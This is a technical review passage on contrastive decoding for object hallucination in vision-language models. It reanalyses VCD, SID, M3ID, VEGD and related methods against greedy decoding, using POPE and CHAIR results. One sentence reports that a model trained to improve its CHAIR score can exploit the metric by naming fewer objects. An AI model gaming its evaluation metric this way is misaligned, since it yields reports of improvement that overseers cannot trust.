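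## Captions and sampled answers: gains that come from greedy decoding

Bendre and colleagues studied the logits under greedy decoding, but the headline results for VCD compare sampling with the method to sampling without it. Besides the subtraction, VCD applies the plausibility constraint, which the baseline does not. The constraint discards unlikely words, which makes sampling less random and can raise a score even if the noised image contributes nothing. Measuring the noised image's contribution therefore requires removing this effect first.

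### How the constraint removes randomness

In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B is asked "Is there a cell phone in the image?" It assigns a probability of 91.2% to the correct answer, "No", and 8.8% to "Yes". Greedy decoding always answers "No", while sampling answers "Yes" about one time in eleven. With β = 0.1, the constraint discards any answer with a probability below a tenth of 91.2%, or 9.12%. This removes "Yes", so sampling also answers "No" every time.

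The constraint discards unlikely answers even when the leading answer is wrong. If the picture had contained a phone, the constraint would have discarded the only correct answer. It helps because models are usually right when they are this confident. But a "Yes" with a probability of 30% is kept and still comes up 30% of the time, and the constraint can raise the chance of a right answer to any yes-or-no question by at most about 9 points.

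Without the subtraction, the constraint is the same as min-p sampling, which *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) presents as a general way to keep sampled text coherent. The constraint has no particular connection to images or hallucination.

Greedy decoding is usually the better choice for questions about images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, compared it with six kinds of sampling, using three models, three benchmarks and three temperatures. In 24 of the 27 settings, greedy decoding beat the best kind of sampling by more than the standard deviation between runs. They argue that a model's uncertainty about an image usually comes from a lack of evidence, so a random draw tends to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Min-p did not reliably beat plain sampling in their tests, so the constraint's benefit varies with the task.

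### The constraint without the subtraction

Yin and colleagues applied the constraint alone to POPE's GQA questions, using sampling and three models. Accuracy rose in all nine cases, by 1.2 to 1.6 points (their text puts the gain at about 2.5%). Full VCD raised it by 1.3 to 2.8 points. The gain from the constraint alone was between about half and nine tenths of VCD's, less than the "nearly all" that they claim.

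The table gives percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B, calculated from the accuracies and yes-rates and averaged over the three sets of GQA questions.

| Decoding | Accuracy | False yeses | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 78.7 | 21.9 | 20.7 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 80.1 | 20.3 | 19.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 80.6 | 27.6 | 11.3 |
| Greedy | 84.8 | 15.3 | 15.2 |

The constraint reduced both errors slightly, as expected when sampling is less random. VCD reduced misses but increased false yeses, the same shift toward "Yes" that appears under greedy decoding. Plain greedy decoding was more accurate than either and hallucinated least. The constraint closed only about a quarter of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding, so the claim that it reduces sampling to greedy search is too strong for β = 0.1.

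The subtraction can itself reduce randomness. If the noisy pass gives two words equal logits, VCD with α = 1 doubles the gap between their clean logits. This has the same effect as halving the sampling temperature, the number that divides the logits before they are converted to probabilities. If one word leads by one logit, its probability rises from 73% to 88%. The GQA results fit this explanation. Sampled VCD scored 2.3 points below greedy VCD, while sampling with the constraint alone scored 4.7 points below plain greedy decoding. Even when VCD is compared with the constraint alone, a gain that seems to come from the noised image may therefore come from sharper probabilities.

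When Leng and colleagues tested different ways of choosing words, VCD's gain depended on the baseline. Without VCD, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the random MSCOCO questions ranged from 79.3% at a temperature of 1.5 to 87.1% with greedy decoding. With VCD, it stayed between 87.0% and 88.5%. The gain was 7.7 points at a temperature of 1.5 but only 1.4 with greedy decoding. Switching to greedy decoding alone would have given 3.8 of the 4.4 points that VCD gained in the headline comparison.

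They also varied β on MME, again with LLaVA-1.5 and α = 1. Every row in this table except the first includes the subtraction.

| Decoding | Four hallucination tasks | All ten perception tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 565.33 | 1279.19 |
| VCD, β = 0 (no constraint) | 577.22 | 1299.04 |
| VCD, β = 0.01 | 583.33 | 1324.44 |
| VCD, β = 0.1 | 591.67 | 1340.89 |
| VCD, β = 0.2 | 591.67 | 1343.06 |
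| VCD, β = 0.5 | 635.00 | 1474.02 |

Without the constraint, VCD's perception score is 20 points above ordinary sampling, well within the spread of 37 to 39 points between runs. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 133 points. On a yes-or-no question, β = 0.5 discards the less likely answer whenever its probability is below one third, so few answers are still random. Raising the subtraction strength α from 0.25 to 1 had much less effect. The perception score stayed between 1312.93 and 1340.89, with no steady trend.

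Leng and colleagues conclude that the constraint is critical to reducing hallucinations. But they did not test the constraint without the subtraction, which would have shown whether VCD needs the noised image.

Yin and colleagues did run that comparison on MME. They don't name the model in the table, but their sampled perception score of 1282.1 suggests it is also LLaVA-1.5. The constraint alone raised the score to 1392.4, and VCD raised it to only 1361.7. Plain greedy decoding reached 1475.1, almost exactly what Leng and colleagues obtained with VCD at β = 0.5. Adding VCD to greedy decoding lowered the score to 1389.9.

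### Captions under the same test

Randomness does more damage in a caption, because the model samples every word. Suppose, for illustration, that words the constraint would discard have a combined probability of 3% at each step. A 100-word caption then has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the model writes the rest of the caption as if that word were right.

Bendre and colleagues asked three models to describe 500 MSCOCO images in detail. Each cell in the table gives CHAIR-S and then CHAIR-I, and lower is better for both. VCD, SID and the constraint-only runs use β = 0.1.

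| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 / 17.3 | 31.2 / 10.4 | 33.5 / 9.1 |
| Constraint only | 53.4 / 16.3 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 29.7 / 8.4 |
| VCD | 57.2 / 17.4 | 28.8 / 8.9 | 33.5 / 9.5 |
| SID | 51.8 / 15.0 | 29.6 / 9.9 | 33.2 / 9.3 |
| Greedy | 50.0 / 13.9 | 22.8 / 7.3 | 29.4 / 8.1 |

Because VCD includes the constraint, the difference between the VCD and constraint-only rows shows the effect of the subtraction. The subtraction raised CHAIR-S by 3.8 points for LLaVA and InternVL3 and by 5.3 for Qwen. For LLaVA, that cancelled nearly all of the constraint's benefit. With 500 captions, a CHAIR-S near 50 has a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way, so no single model's increase is conclusive, but CHAIR-S rose for all three.

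Yin and colleagues likewise found lower CHAIR scores with the constraint alone than with VCD, and the lowest with greedy decoding. In their test, however, VCD also did worse than plain sampling. Their CHAIR-S was 21.6 with greedy decoding, 22.4 with the constraint alone, 23.2 with sampling and 25.8 with VCD. These scores are much lower than the LLaVA scores in the table, probably because the captions were shorter. In *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) obtained 21.3 from LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding and a limit of 64 tokens, and 47.9 with a limit of 256. Bendre and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens.

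However, length does not explain VCD's poor results. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) compared VCD with greedy decoding on 400 images at limits of 64, 80 and 128 tokens. Average caption lengths matched to within a word. VCD raised CHAIR-I by 1.0 to 2.4 points across the three limits and barely changed CHAIR-S. The margins of error are about as large as these differences. If VCD sampled its words, as in the original method, randomness alone could also account for the rise.

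Constrained captions still differ greatly from greedy ones. On 60 open-ended questions, Bendre and colleagues compared the sets of distinct tokens in LLaVA's answers. The overlap with the greedy answer was 34% for plain sampling, 41% with β = 0.1 and 97% with β = 1. This measure exaggerates the distance, because one early difference can change everything that follows. The CHAIR results suggest that discarding the least likely words is enough to prevent many invented objects, even when the wording still differs from the greedy caption.

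Mismatched baselines can also make VCD look worse. In *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026), VCD uses nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, while the paper's own method uses greedy decoding. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Song and colleagues found an 8.1-point gap in CHAIR-S between nucleus sampling and greedy decoding alone. A method that beats VCD in such a comparison may do so because it uses greedy decoding.

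### Does the subtraction favour real objects?

Bendre and colleagues also recorded the contrastive adjustment for each object word in the captions. With VCD, the adjustment was positive more often for hallucinated objects than for real ones, so at face value VCD favours hallucinations. The adjustment was positive for 66.5% of the hallucinated objects and 61.1% of the real ones with LLaVA, 51.1% and 37.5% with Qwen, and 68.3% and 54.7% with InternVL3.

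But the model chose these words after the adjustment, so they are a selected sample. Suppose "fork" is an invented object that narrowly leads in the clean pass at ten points in a set of captions. VCD lowers it at eight of them and raises it at two. The eight lowered forks may lose their lead and never appear. VCD would then have raised every fork in the finished captions, even though it had removed most of the original ten. If models are less confident about invented objects than real ones, this selection would affect invented objects more and could produce the pattern that Bendre and colleagues found.

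A better sample in their appendix covers the object words among the ten highest-scoring candidates at every step, whether or not the model used them. In this sample, VCD on LLaVA raised the scores of 53.3% of the real objects and 49.7% of the hallucinated ones, so the reversal disappears. They say only SID on LLaVA shows the intended pattern, raising the scores of 58.7% of the real objects and lowering those of 61.2% of the hallucinated ones.

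Counting raised and lowered words is a poor test, though, because adding the same number to every word's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A better test is whether the logits of real objects rise relative to those of hallucinated ones. The next table shows the average adjustment for real candidates minus the average for hallucinated candidates, in logits.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
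|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| ICD | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.05 |
| SID | +0.70 | +0.34 | +0.66 |

By this measure, SID favours real objects on all three models, while VCD doesn't favour them to any useful degree on any of the three. In these captions, noise reduced support for real and invented objects by about the same amount. This counts against the weaker defence of VCD, which holds that real objects lose more support.

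SID's advantage did not reliably produce better captions. Its CHAIR-S was lower than the constraint's for LLaVA but 6.1 points higher for Qwen and 3.5 points higher for InternVL3. The averages combine candidates from different steps, but a word competes only with others at the same step, so a favourable average may change few of the choices that matter.

### Random numbers in place of the contrast

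As a further control, Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's adjustment with random numbers that had the same mean (0.026) and standard deviation (0.380), and kept the constraint. LLaVA's CHAIR-S fell from 57.2 to 51.4, and CHAIR-I from 17.4 to 14.1. For SID, a matching replacement made almost no difference (51.5 against 51.8). They conclude that the adjustment carries no signal specific to hallucination.

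The description of the numbers as "sampled independently at each generation step" could mean one number per step or a separate one for every word. One number per step would add the same amount to every logit and change nothing, so the control would just be sampling with the constraint.

Using a separate number for every word would change little more. Ordinary sampling is equivalent to adding a random number to each logit, drawn from a particular distribution with a standard deviation of 1.28, and taking the word with the highest total. Extra noise with a standard deviation of 0.38 raises the combined standard deviation to 1.34, which has roughly the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.04.

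On either interpretation, the replacement is nearly equivalent to the constraint-only run, which scored 53.4. The experiment therefore mostly repeats the earlier finding that LLaVA's captions improve when VCD's subtraction is removed. It does not show that random numbers help, and the 2-point gap between the two runs gives a rough idea of how much CHAIR-S varies by chance.

### Omissions and object recall

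A model that fails to detect a cup has to answer "no" to a POPE question about it, but it can leave the cup out of a caption. CHAIR doesn't count omissions as errors, so noise could hide much of an image without raising CHAIR-S.

Omissions can even make CHAIR-I look worse. Suppose a caption of the clean image names five real objects and one invented one, for a CHAIR-I of 17%. With noise, the model names only two of the real objects and the same invented one, so CHAIR-I doubles to 33% although the model has invented nothing new. A higher CHAIR-I on noised images is therefore weak evidence that noise causes hallucination unless we also know how many real objects the captions name.

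Object recall, the share of an image's annotated objects that the caption mentions, supplies the missing information. If noise mainly hides objects, subtracting the noisy pass should promote the hidden ones, and VCD should find more real objects than the same decoding without it. Song and colleagues report these percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Decoding | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
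| Nucleus sampling | 56.0 | 16.4 | 73.4 |
| VCD | 55.4 | 15.7 | 75.6 |
| Greedy | 47.9 | 13.6 | 78.1 |

With VCD, captions mentioned slightly more real objects than with nucleus sampling but fewer than with greedy decoding. Song and colleagues say they built VCD on greedy decoding. If so, the subtraction made captions less complete and less accurate. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA showed the same pattern. These captions show no sign of the promotion of hidden objects that reduces misses on POPE.

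Recall also shows when a method lowers CHAIR by making the model name fewer objects. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, warn that a model trained to improve its CHAIR score can exploit the measure this way. Song and colleagues found a similar problem with their own method, which changes the model's attention to the image. When they raised its strength from 0.5 to 0.7, CHAIR-S dropped from 24.2 to 1.4, but recall dropped from 68.2% to 8.9%.

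### Where contrastive methods beat greedy decoding

*Revisit What You See* (Cho and Kim, 2025) makes a fairer comparison by using greedy decoding for every method, and reports CHAIR along with an F1 score for the objects mentioned. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SID beat plain greedy decoding on all three measures, lowering CHAIR-S from 53.8 to 50.6 and CHAIR-I from 14.7 to 13.6, and raising F1 from 82.3 to 83.3. This agrees with the candidate-word results, where SID favoured real objects most strongly on LLaVA. However, the improvement is small for a sample of 500 images, and SID had worse CHAIR scores than greedy decoding on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

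VCD raised CHAIR-I on all three models. F1 fell on LLaVA and rose by less than half a point on the other two. CODE, another contrastive method, compares the image with the model's own description of it. It had the lowest CHAIR-S on Qwen, 17.0 against 35.2 for greedy decoding, but F1 fell from 79.9 to 48.5 while CHAIR-I rose only slightly, which suggests that recall dropped sharply.

VCD does better in Song and colleagues' results on MMHal-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about images. It lowered LLaVA's hallucination rate from 55.4% under greedy decoding to 52.1%. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so the gain is about three answers.

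The clearest gain over greedy decoding is in models that take sound as input. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that one contrastive method, AAD, raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on the SAKURA benchmark from 69.6% to 82.7%, far beyond the margins of error. AAD added only 1.1 points for DeSTA2.5-Audio, and it lowered Audio Flamingo 3's average on another benchmark from 75.0% to 73.9%. Contrastive decoding can therefore improve on greedy decoding, but a large gain on one model doesn't reliably predict a gain on another.

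## Contrasts that choose which evidence to remove

The best reply to VCD's critics is the weaker defence, which accepts that noise may hide detail without inducing any hallucinations. On this view, the contrast only requires that the noise remove visual evidence, and the main problem is that it does so indiscriminately. Several later methods instead target specific evidence for removal.

### The adjustment as a measure of evidence

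A word's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every word in that pass. Up to a constant, the contrastive adjustment is therefore

log p(word | clean image) − log p(word | noisy image)

This measures how far the hidden detail supports the word. Nothing in the definition refers to hallucination.

In a made-up example, a photograph contains a small cup. Asked whether there is a cup, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 40% on the clean image and 10% on the noised one, where the cup is no longer visible. With α = 1, VCD squares the clean odds and divides by the noisy odds. Clean odds of 2 to 3 and noisy odds of 1 to 9 give 4 to 1, so the answer changes to a correct "Yes" at 80%. VCD fixed the error by subtracting a pass that missed the cup, not one that hallucinated. But if the object were a vase that the model half mistakes for a cup, the same numbers would give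 a confident false "Yes".

Even when the detail points the right way, there has to be a reason to count it again. Write the clean lead of "Yes" as b + k × e. Here b comes from the prior and from whatever the noise leaves visible, e is the weight the hidden detail deserves, and k is the fraction of that weight the model gives it. The noisy lead is b, so VCD's lead is

b + (1 + α) × k × e

With α = 1, this is correct only if k = 1/2. If the model already weighs the detail properly, k = 1 and VCD counts the same evidence twice.

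The argument therefore works when the hidden detail is reliable and the model underuses it. It fails for misread details, and it can fail for true words that the prior already predicts, since these gain little from the contrast. *Mitigating Manifold Departure*, a 2026 ICML paper, raises the second objection, arguing that language priors can help as well as harm and that suppressing them blindly degrades the output. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) add that altered images differ from the natural images a model was trained on. Some of the difference between the passes may therefore come from the unusual input.

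### Removing the whole image

Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, give the argument its most explicit form. In their method, M3ID, the second pass has no image. They assume that a model gradually loses track of the picture as it writes, so that its log-probabilities become a blend:

clean = γ × ideal + (1 − γ) × no image

Solving for the ideal gives

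ideal = clean + ((1 − γ) / γ) × (clean − no image)

This is VCD's formula with α = (1 − γ) / γ. They set γ to e^(−λt) at the t-th token, so α is e^(λt) − 1. With λ = 0.02, the correction starts at zero, reaches VCD's usual strength around the 35th token and is more than six times that strength by the hundredth.

In captions from LLaVA, the predictions with and without the image became more alike as the text went on, and invented objects became more frequent. This is weaker support than it looks, because captions tend to name the clearest objects first, so later ones would be harder even if the model used the image just as much throughout. Favero and colleagues also acknowledge that the two predictions can agree harmlessly. For example, the model doesn't need the image to complete "Peanut bu" as "Peanut butter". M3ID therefore makes no correction when the top word's probability exceeds a threshold.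 In their best caption setting the threshold is 0.3, so M3ID also leaves uncorrected any invented object that the model gives a probability above 30%.

The caption results depend strongly on λ. These are for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, an older version than LLaVA-1.5.

| Decoding | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Annotated objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 17.8 | 8.0 | 53.5% |
| M3ID, λ = 0.001 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 53.7% |
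| M3ID, λ = 0.02 | 13.6 | 5.8 | 55.0% |
| M3ID, λ = 0.03 | 14.7 | 6.2 | 52.0% |
| M3ID, λ = 0.1 | 16.3 | 7.2 | 45.5% |

At its best setting, M3ID lowered both CHAIR scores without naming fewer real objects. The baseline samples at a temperature of 0.2, where a one-logit lead gives a 99% probability, and M3ID always takes the top word, so randomness can explain only a little of the gap. This is better evidence than most VCD comparisons provide. At λ = 0.1 the captions lost real objects, as expected from the k in the formula above when the correction is too strong. In Favero and colleagues' example of a dog on a leash, M3ID may leave out the man holding the leash because the prior already makes him likely.

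They also report yes-rates on POPE, so both error rates can be calculated. Averaged over the three question sets, false yeses fell from 69% to 53% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 70% to 34% for the 13-billion one. Misses rose from 1% to 7% and from 3% to 11%. This is the opposite of what noise did to LLaVA-1.5. The paper doesn't list the second pass's answers, but the subtraction can reverse a "Yes" only if the model leans towards "Yes" more strongly without the image than with it. That must have happened on at least a third of the 13-billion model's questions about absent objects. The prior reading fits a missing image much better than a noised one.

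It is less clear that M3ID improved the models' discrimination. The sensitivity measure d′ rose from about 1.4 to 1.6 for the larger model but fell from 1.8 to 1.4 for the smaller one. Both models had answered "Yes" to 84% of the questions, so any push towards "No" would have helped, and the experiment had no constant-shift control.

### Shrinking the image or adding the object

Lee and colleagues compared four second views, of which only editing adds evidence instead of removing it. For the question "Is there a car in the image?", they gave the image editor InstructPix2Pix the instruction "a car".

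The table averages their POPE accuracies over the random, popular and adversarial questions.

| Second view | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 77.0 | 81.2 | 84.0 |
| Noise | 81.4 | 83.7 | 85.4 |
| No image | 83.9 | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| Shrunken | 83.4 | 84.9 | 86.3 |
| Edited | 84.3 | 82.3 | 83.6 |

Editing was the best view for InstructBLIP and the worst for the other two, probably because it can correct only false yeses. When the object is absent, the edited picture contains it, so the second pass gives a confident "Yes" and the subtraction pushes towards "No". When the object is present, the edit changes little. If the model had missed the object, the edited picture may show it more clearly, and the subtraction then makes the miss worse. Editing should therefore help in proportion to a model's false yeses. In the sampled results of Leng and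 colleagues, those were 30.5% for InstructBLIP, 17.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.0% for Qwen-VL. The models rank the same way by the effect of editing here, with gains of 7.3 and 1.1 points for the first two and a loss of 0.4 points for Qwen-VL.

Three models are too few to be conclusive, and Lee and colleagues don't separate the two errors. But the pattern suggests that a contrast can target hallucinations, provided its second view supports the false answer more strongly than the original does. The edited view does this without making the model hallucinate, because the object is in the edited picture.

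Without an image, InstructBLIP mostly answered neither "Yes" nor "No", yet subtracting this no-image pass raised its accuracy by 6.9 points. Only the relative logits of the two words matter, so the second pass need not produce a plausible wrong answer.

The sizes of the gains are harder to interpret. LLaVA-1.5's baseline on the random questions is 83.2%, which matches Leng and colleagues' result with sampling (83.29%), not their result with greedy decoding (87.10%). All four contrasts also include a plausibility constraint with β = 0.2. Yin and colleagues' greedy results for LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO average 85.5%, slightly above every figure in the LLaVA-1.5 column.

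### Masking the most salient region

If the problem is that noise is added without regard to the image's content, hiding the objects should give a better contrast. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) locates them with DINO, an image encoder trained on pictures without captions. It averages the attention maps of DINO's last layer and covers the areas with the most attention in a neutral colour. The mask doesn't depend on the question, so each image needs only one.

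On POPE, accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 84.7% to 89.5% on the random questions and from 77.4% to 81.9% on the adversarial ones. VCD reached 87.6% and 79.4%. Qwen-VL gained just under two points on each set. The paper improved the MSCOCO questions by using RePOPE's corrected labels, but those questions no longer split evenly between present and absent objects. Accuracy and F1 are therefore not enough to calculate the false-positive and false-negative rates, and the paper gives no yes-rates, greedy baseline or answers from the masked view.

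One of its own tests raises doubts about the explanation. The default setting covers 80% of the picture, which is a great deal more than the most salient object. Covering only 20% changed F1 on MSCOCO by at most half a point. If the contrast worked by removing the evidence for particular objects, the amount removed ought to matter more than that. The gain may come largely from something that all the settings share, such as the plausibility constraint. (The printed formula for the mask also selects the *least* salient areas, contrary to the text, though this may be only a sign error on the page.)

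### Masking what the question is about

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Where It Matters*, choose which region to cover separately for each question. Their method, VEGD, runs the model once and picks six attention heads whose attention to the image is concentrated in a few places. It averages their attention maps and covers every patch with above-average attention. It then directs attention in the last seven layers of both passes to those patches, so that the second pass still attends to the covered area instead of using evidence from elsewhere in the image.

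Unlike VCD, VEGD subtracts the masked pass only when the two passes' probabilities are far apart, with a total variation distance of at least 0.5. Otherwise it adds three times the masked pass's logits to the main ones.

On yes-or-no questions, if "Yes" and "No" share all the probability, only the addition can reverse the main pass's preferred answer under this rule. A distance of 0.5 means that masking moved the probability of "Yes" by at least 50 percentage points, so the main pass must favour the answer that masking weakened, and the subtraction can only reinforce it.

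For example, suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% in the main pass and 35% in the masked pass. VEGD adds the passes and gives "No" a probability of 81%, while VCD's formula gives "Yes" 81% from the same numbers. If the object in question is not in the image, VEGD has removed a hallucination by relying on the pass with the evidence hidden, which is the reverse of contrastive decoding.

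The addition also makes sampling much less random. When the two passes agree exactly, the logits quadruple, and an answer that leads its only rival by one logit is sampled 98% of the time instead of 73%. This matters because Li, Wang and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1 throughout and report no greedy baseline. For LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial MSCOCO questions, VEGD raised accuracy from 75.9% to 81.4%. But a separate diagnostic test recorded the unmodified model's favoured answer on 2,763 of those 3,000 questions, and that answer was right on 2,247 of them, or 81.3%. Greedy decoding would tie with VEGD if it got 196 of the remaining 237 right.

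However, the errors were different. The published accuracy and F1 imply that VEGD answered "Yes" for 23% of the absent objects and missed 14% of the present ones. In the diagnostic test, the unmodified model, judged by its top answer, said "Yes" for 30% of the absent objects and missed 5% of the present ones. VEGD reduced hallucination, but apparently by moving the threshold towards "No".

In captions of up to 64 tokens, VEGD lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 25.2 with sampling to 20.6 and raised object recall from 55.9% to 62.4%. Song and colleagues measured a CHAIR-S of 21.3 for the same model and caption length with greedy decoding alone. The images may differ, but the scores are close enough that VEGD should also be compared with greedy decoding on the same images. VEGD also improved CHAIR and recall for five newer models, again compared with sampling.

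The study's most relevant finding for the dispute is that hiding evidence sometimes removed hallucinations instead of causing them. In a masking test, covering a misleading region of the image corrected 23.5% of a selected group of false "yes" answers.

### A second view trained to hallucinate

If noise fails because it doesn't produce real hallucinations, one remedy is to learn an image representation that does. In *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) copied the small network that passes image information to LLaVA-1.5's language model. They trained the copy on hallucinated answers from preference datasets, which pair good and bad answers to the same question. Using the copy, with the rest of the model unchanged, makes the model more likely to give the bad answer. At each decoding step, the method subtracts this second version's logits.

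The next table gives percentages averaged over the three POPE sets, with errors calculated from accuracy and F1. The trained views are those that learned only from bad answers. The second row averages Yin and colleagues' MSCOCO results.

| Decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Accuracy | False yeses | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline in this study | 85.0 | 7.0 | 23.0 |
| Greedy, from Yin and colleagues | 85.5 | 5.2 | 23.7 |
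| Trained on RLHF-V | 85.5 | 5.4 | 23.7 |
| Trained on VLFeedback | 85.4 | 5.4 | 23.7 |
| Trained on BPO | 85.9 | 6.9 | 21.3 |
| Trained on RLAIF-V | 86.1 | 9.3 | 18.6 |

Two of the four trained views gave almost exactly the same results as plain greedy decoding. The other two, like VCD, produced fewer misses and more false yeses. So even a view trained on real hallucinations didn't reduce hallucination on POPE below the greedy level. Perhaps the copy learned little about yes-or-no questions because the preference data come largely from longer answers.

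A comparison of second views supports the same conclusion. On one POPE set, accuracy was 86.25% with the view trained on BPO and 86.13% with an unrelated photograph chosen at random, a difference of about four questions. A second view evidently doesn't need to imitate hallucinations to raise this score.

The learned view did better on open-ended questions. With the BPO data, it raised the score on MM-Vet, a general test, from 23.7 to 29.4, compared with 24.4 for VCD and 25.1 for the random photograph. But DPO, a standard way of training directly on preferred and rejected answers, reached 29.7 with the same data, so much of the gain may come from the data rather than the contrast. Contrasting with the learned view left general performance on SEED-Bench almost unchanged (58.6%), while DPO lowered it to 54.5% and VCD to 57.0%.

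Chen, Yan and colleagues also show what the model outputs when given the second views, but only for single examples. With their learned view, the model mentioned a motorcycle and people that were not in the picture. It did not hallucinate when given the noised image, and they warn that subtracting such a pass may lower the probability of the right answer.

### Separating two effects of noise

*Beyond Blind Noising* keeps the noise and tries to separate its effect into two parts. Most vision-language models use an image encoder trained to match pictures with text. The paper's main finding is that noise affects encoders trained on images alone differently, damaging the visual structure in their output without triggering hallucinations.

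This suggests a different kind of subtraction. The changes in both encoders contain lost structure, but only the change in the language-trained encoder also contains a push towards hallucination. Comparing it with the change in the self-supervised encoder should therefore isolate the push. The method, Disentangled Visual Rectification, then removes the push without extra training.

The logic depends on the two encoders losing the same structure. They represent images differently, so one may discard a faint cup that the other keeps, and the difference would then include some ordinary lost evidence. We can also tell whether an encoder's output triggers a hallucination only when a language model answers from it, so the critical evidence would be those answers, divided into false yeses and misses.

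According to the paper's lay summary, the improvement is roughly five times VCD's error reduction across major benchmarks. This ratio means little without the baseline. VCD's headline gain for LLaVA-1.5 was 4.4 points over sampling, from 83.3%. Five times that gain would take accuracy past 100%, so the ratio must come from comparisons in which VCD gained much less. It supports the view that better contrasts than VCD exist, but doesn't by itself confirm that noise has two separable effects.

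### Noise that reduces hallucination

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Poison as Cure*, show that changing an image need not increase hallucination. They search for a faint pattern of noise that improves the model's answers, without using the correct answers. They look for noise that makes the model's answer to the question agree with its unprompted description of the same image, and makes both differ from its description of a heavily noised copy. The method treats the model as a black box, so it tries small random changes and estimates from the results how to adjust the noise.

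Accuracy rose on all three POPE sets for all eight models, by between 0.3 and 2.8 points. For LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial questions, precision rose from 74.5% to 75.3% and recall from 90.7% to 92.0%. False yeses fell from about 31% to 30% and misses from 9% to 8%, so a shift towards "Yes" or "No" can't explain the gain. The gain is small, though, the paper gives no margins of error, and some settings were tuned for each model.

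Gaussian noise of the same strength did worse than the optimised noise on every model, by 1.6 points on average for the adversarial questions. The optimised noise had raised scores by 1.2 points over the original images, so Gaussian noise at this strength lowered them by only about 0.4 points.

That also limits what the result shows about VCD. The optimised noise is nearly invisible, and at eight times the default strength, performance fell below that on the original images. The result refutes the general claim that perturbing an image makes a model hallucinate more, but it doesn't show what VCD's far heavier noise does. In a test on InternVL2, the heavily noised copy also helped less than the aim of agreement between answer and description. Accuracy rose from 82.0% to 83.1% with only the agreement aim, and to 82.7% with only the aims that use the noised copy.

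In the same study, VCD alone raised LLaVA-1.5's adversarial accuracy from 79.8% to 81.3%, slightly more than the optimised noise did, and lowered both errors. But less random decoding would have the same effect, and the paper doesn't specify whether its baseline was greedy.

### What the studies report

A higher score is relevant to the dispute only if we know which type of error decreased and whether greedy decoding would have done as well. Few of the studies report both. In the table, "recoverable" means that readers can calculate the yes-rate from other published scores.

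| Second view or change | Models tested on POPE | Gain in POPE accuracy (points) | Greedy baseline | Yes-rate | Second view's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image (M3ID) | LLaVA 7B, 13B | 5.4 and 13.7 | No, temperature 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Noise, no image, shrinking, editing (Lee and colleagues) | InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL | −0.4 to 7.3 | Apparently not | In charts | In charts |
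| Salient region (Chen, Liu and Qiu) | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL | 1.8 to 4.9 | No | No | No |
| Question's region (VEGD) | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, ShareGPT4V | 4.4 to 7.2 | No, but nearly recoverable for one set | Recoverable | No |
| Learned view (Chen, Yan and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5 | −0.3 to 2.1 | Not stated | Recoverable | One example |
| Optimised noise (Zhang, Tao and colleagues) | Eight models | 0.3 to 2.8 | Not stated | Recoverable | Not applicable |

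M3ID's yes-rates and the results with edited images are the most relevant to the dispute, because they suggest which second views can remove false yeses. The salient-region scores do not help determine which interpretation is right.

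## How an evaluation can separate lost evidence from hallucination

A benchmark score for contrastive decoding shows whether the answers improved, but not how the noise affected the model. Yin and colleagues end their paper with three criteria for using such scores to judge whether a method reduces hallucination. An evaluation needs further controls, most of which change the image, to determine whether the noisy pass hallucinates or merely lacks evidence.

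### Three criteria for a fair score

Yin and colleagues ask evaluators to account for the decoding strategy. Evaluators can compare a method against greedy decoding, and against the plausibility constraint alone, to see how much of its gain comes from reduced randomness.

They also warn against methods that change answers in only one direction, as VCD did on POPE. This is too strict if taken literally, because a method that removed every false yes and changed nothing else would also change answers in only one direction. A better test is whether the method changes wrong answers more selectively than a constant shift does.

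The third criterion is to report how many correct answers the method makes wrong. Suppose two methods each gain a net 30 correct answers on 3,000 questions, an improvement of one percentage point. The first corrects 40 answers and spoils 10, while the second corrects 400 and spoils 370. Chance variation in such a gain is typically about the square root of the number of changed answers, which is roughly 7 for the first method and 28 for the second. Only the first gain is clearly more than luck.

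These counts are most useful when split by error, since only fewer false yeses mean less hallucination on POPE.

### The noisy pass on its own

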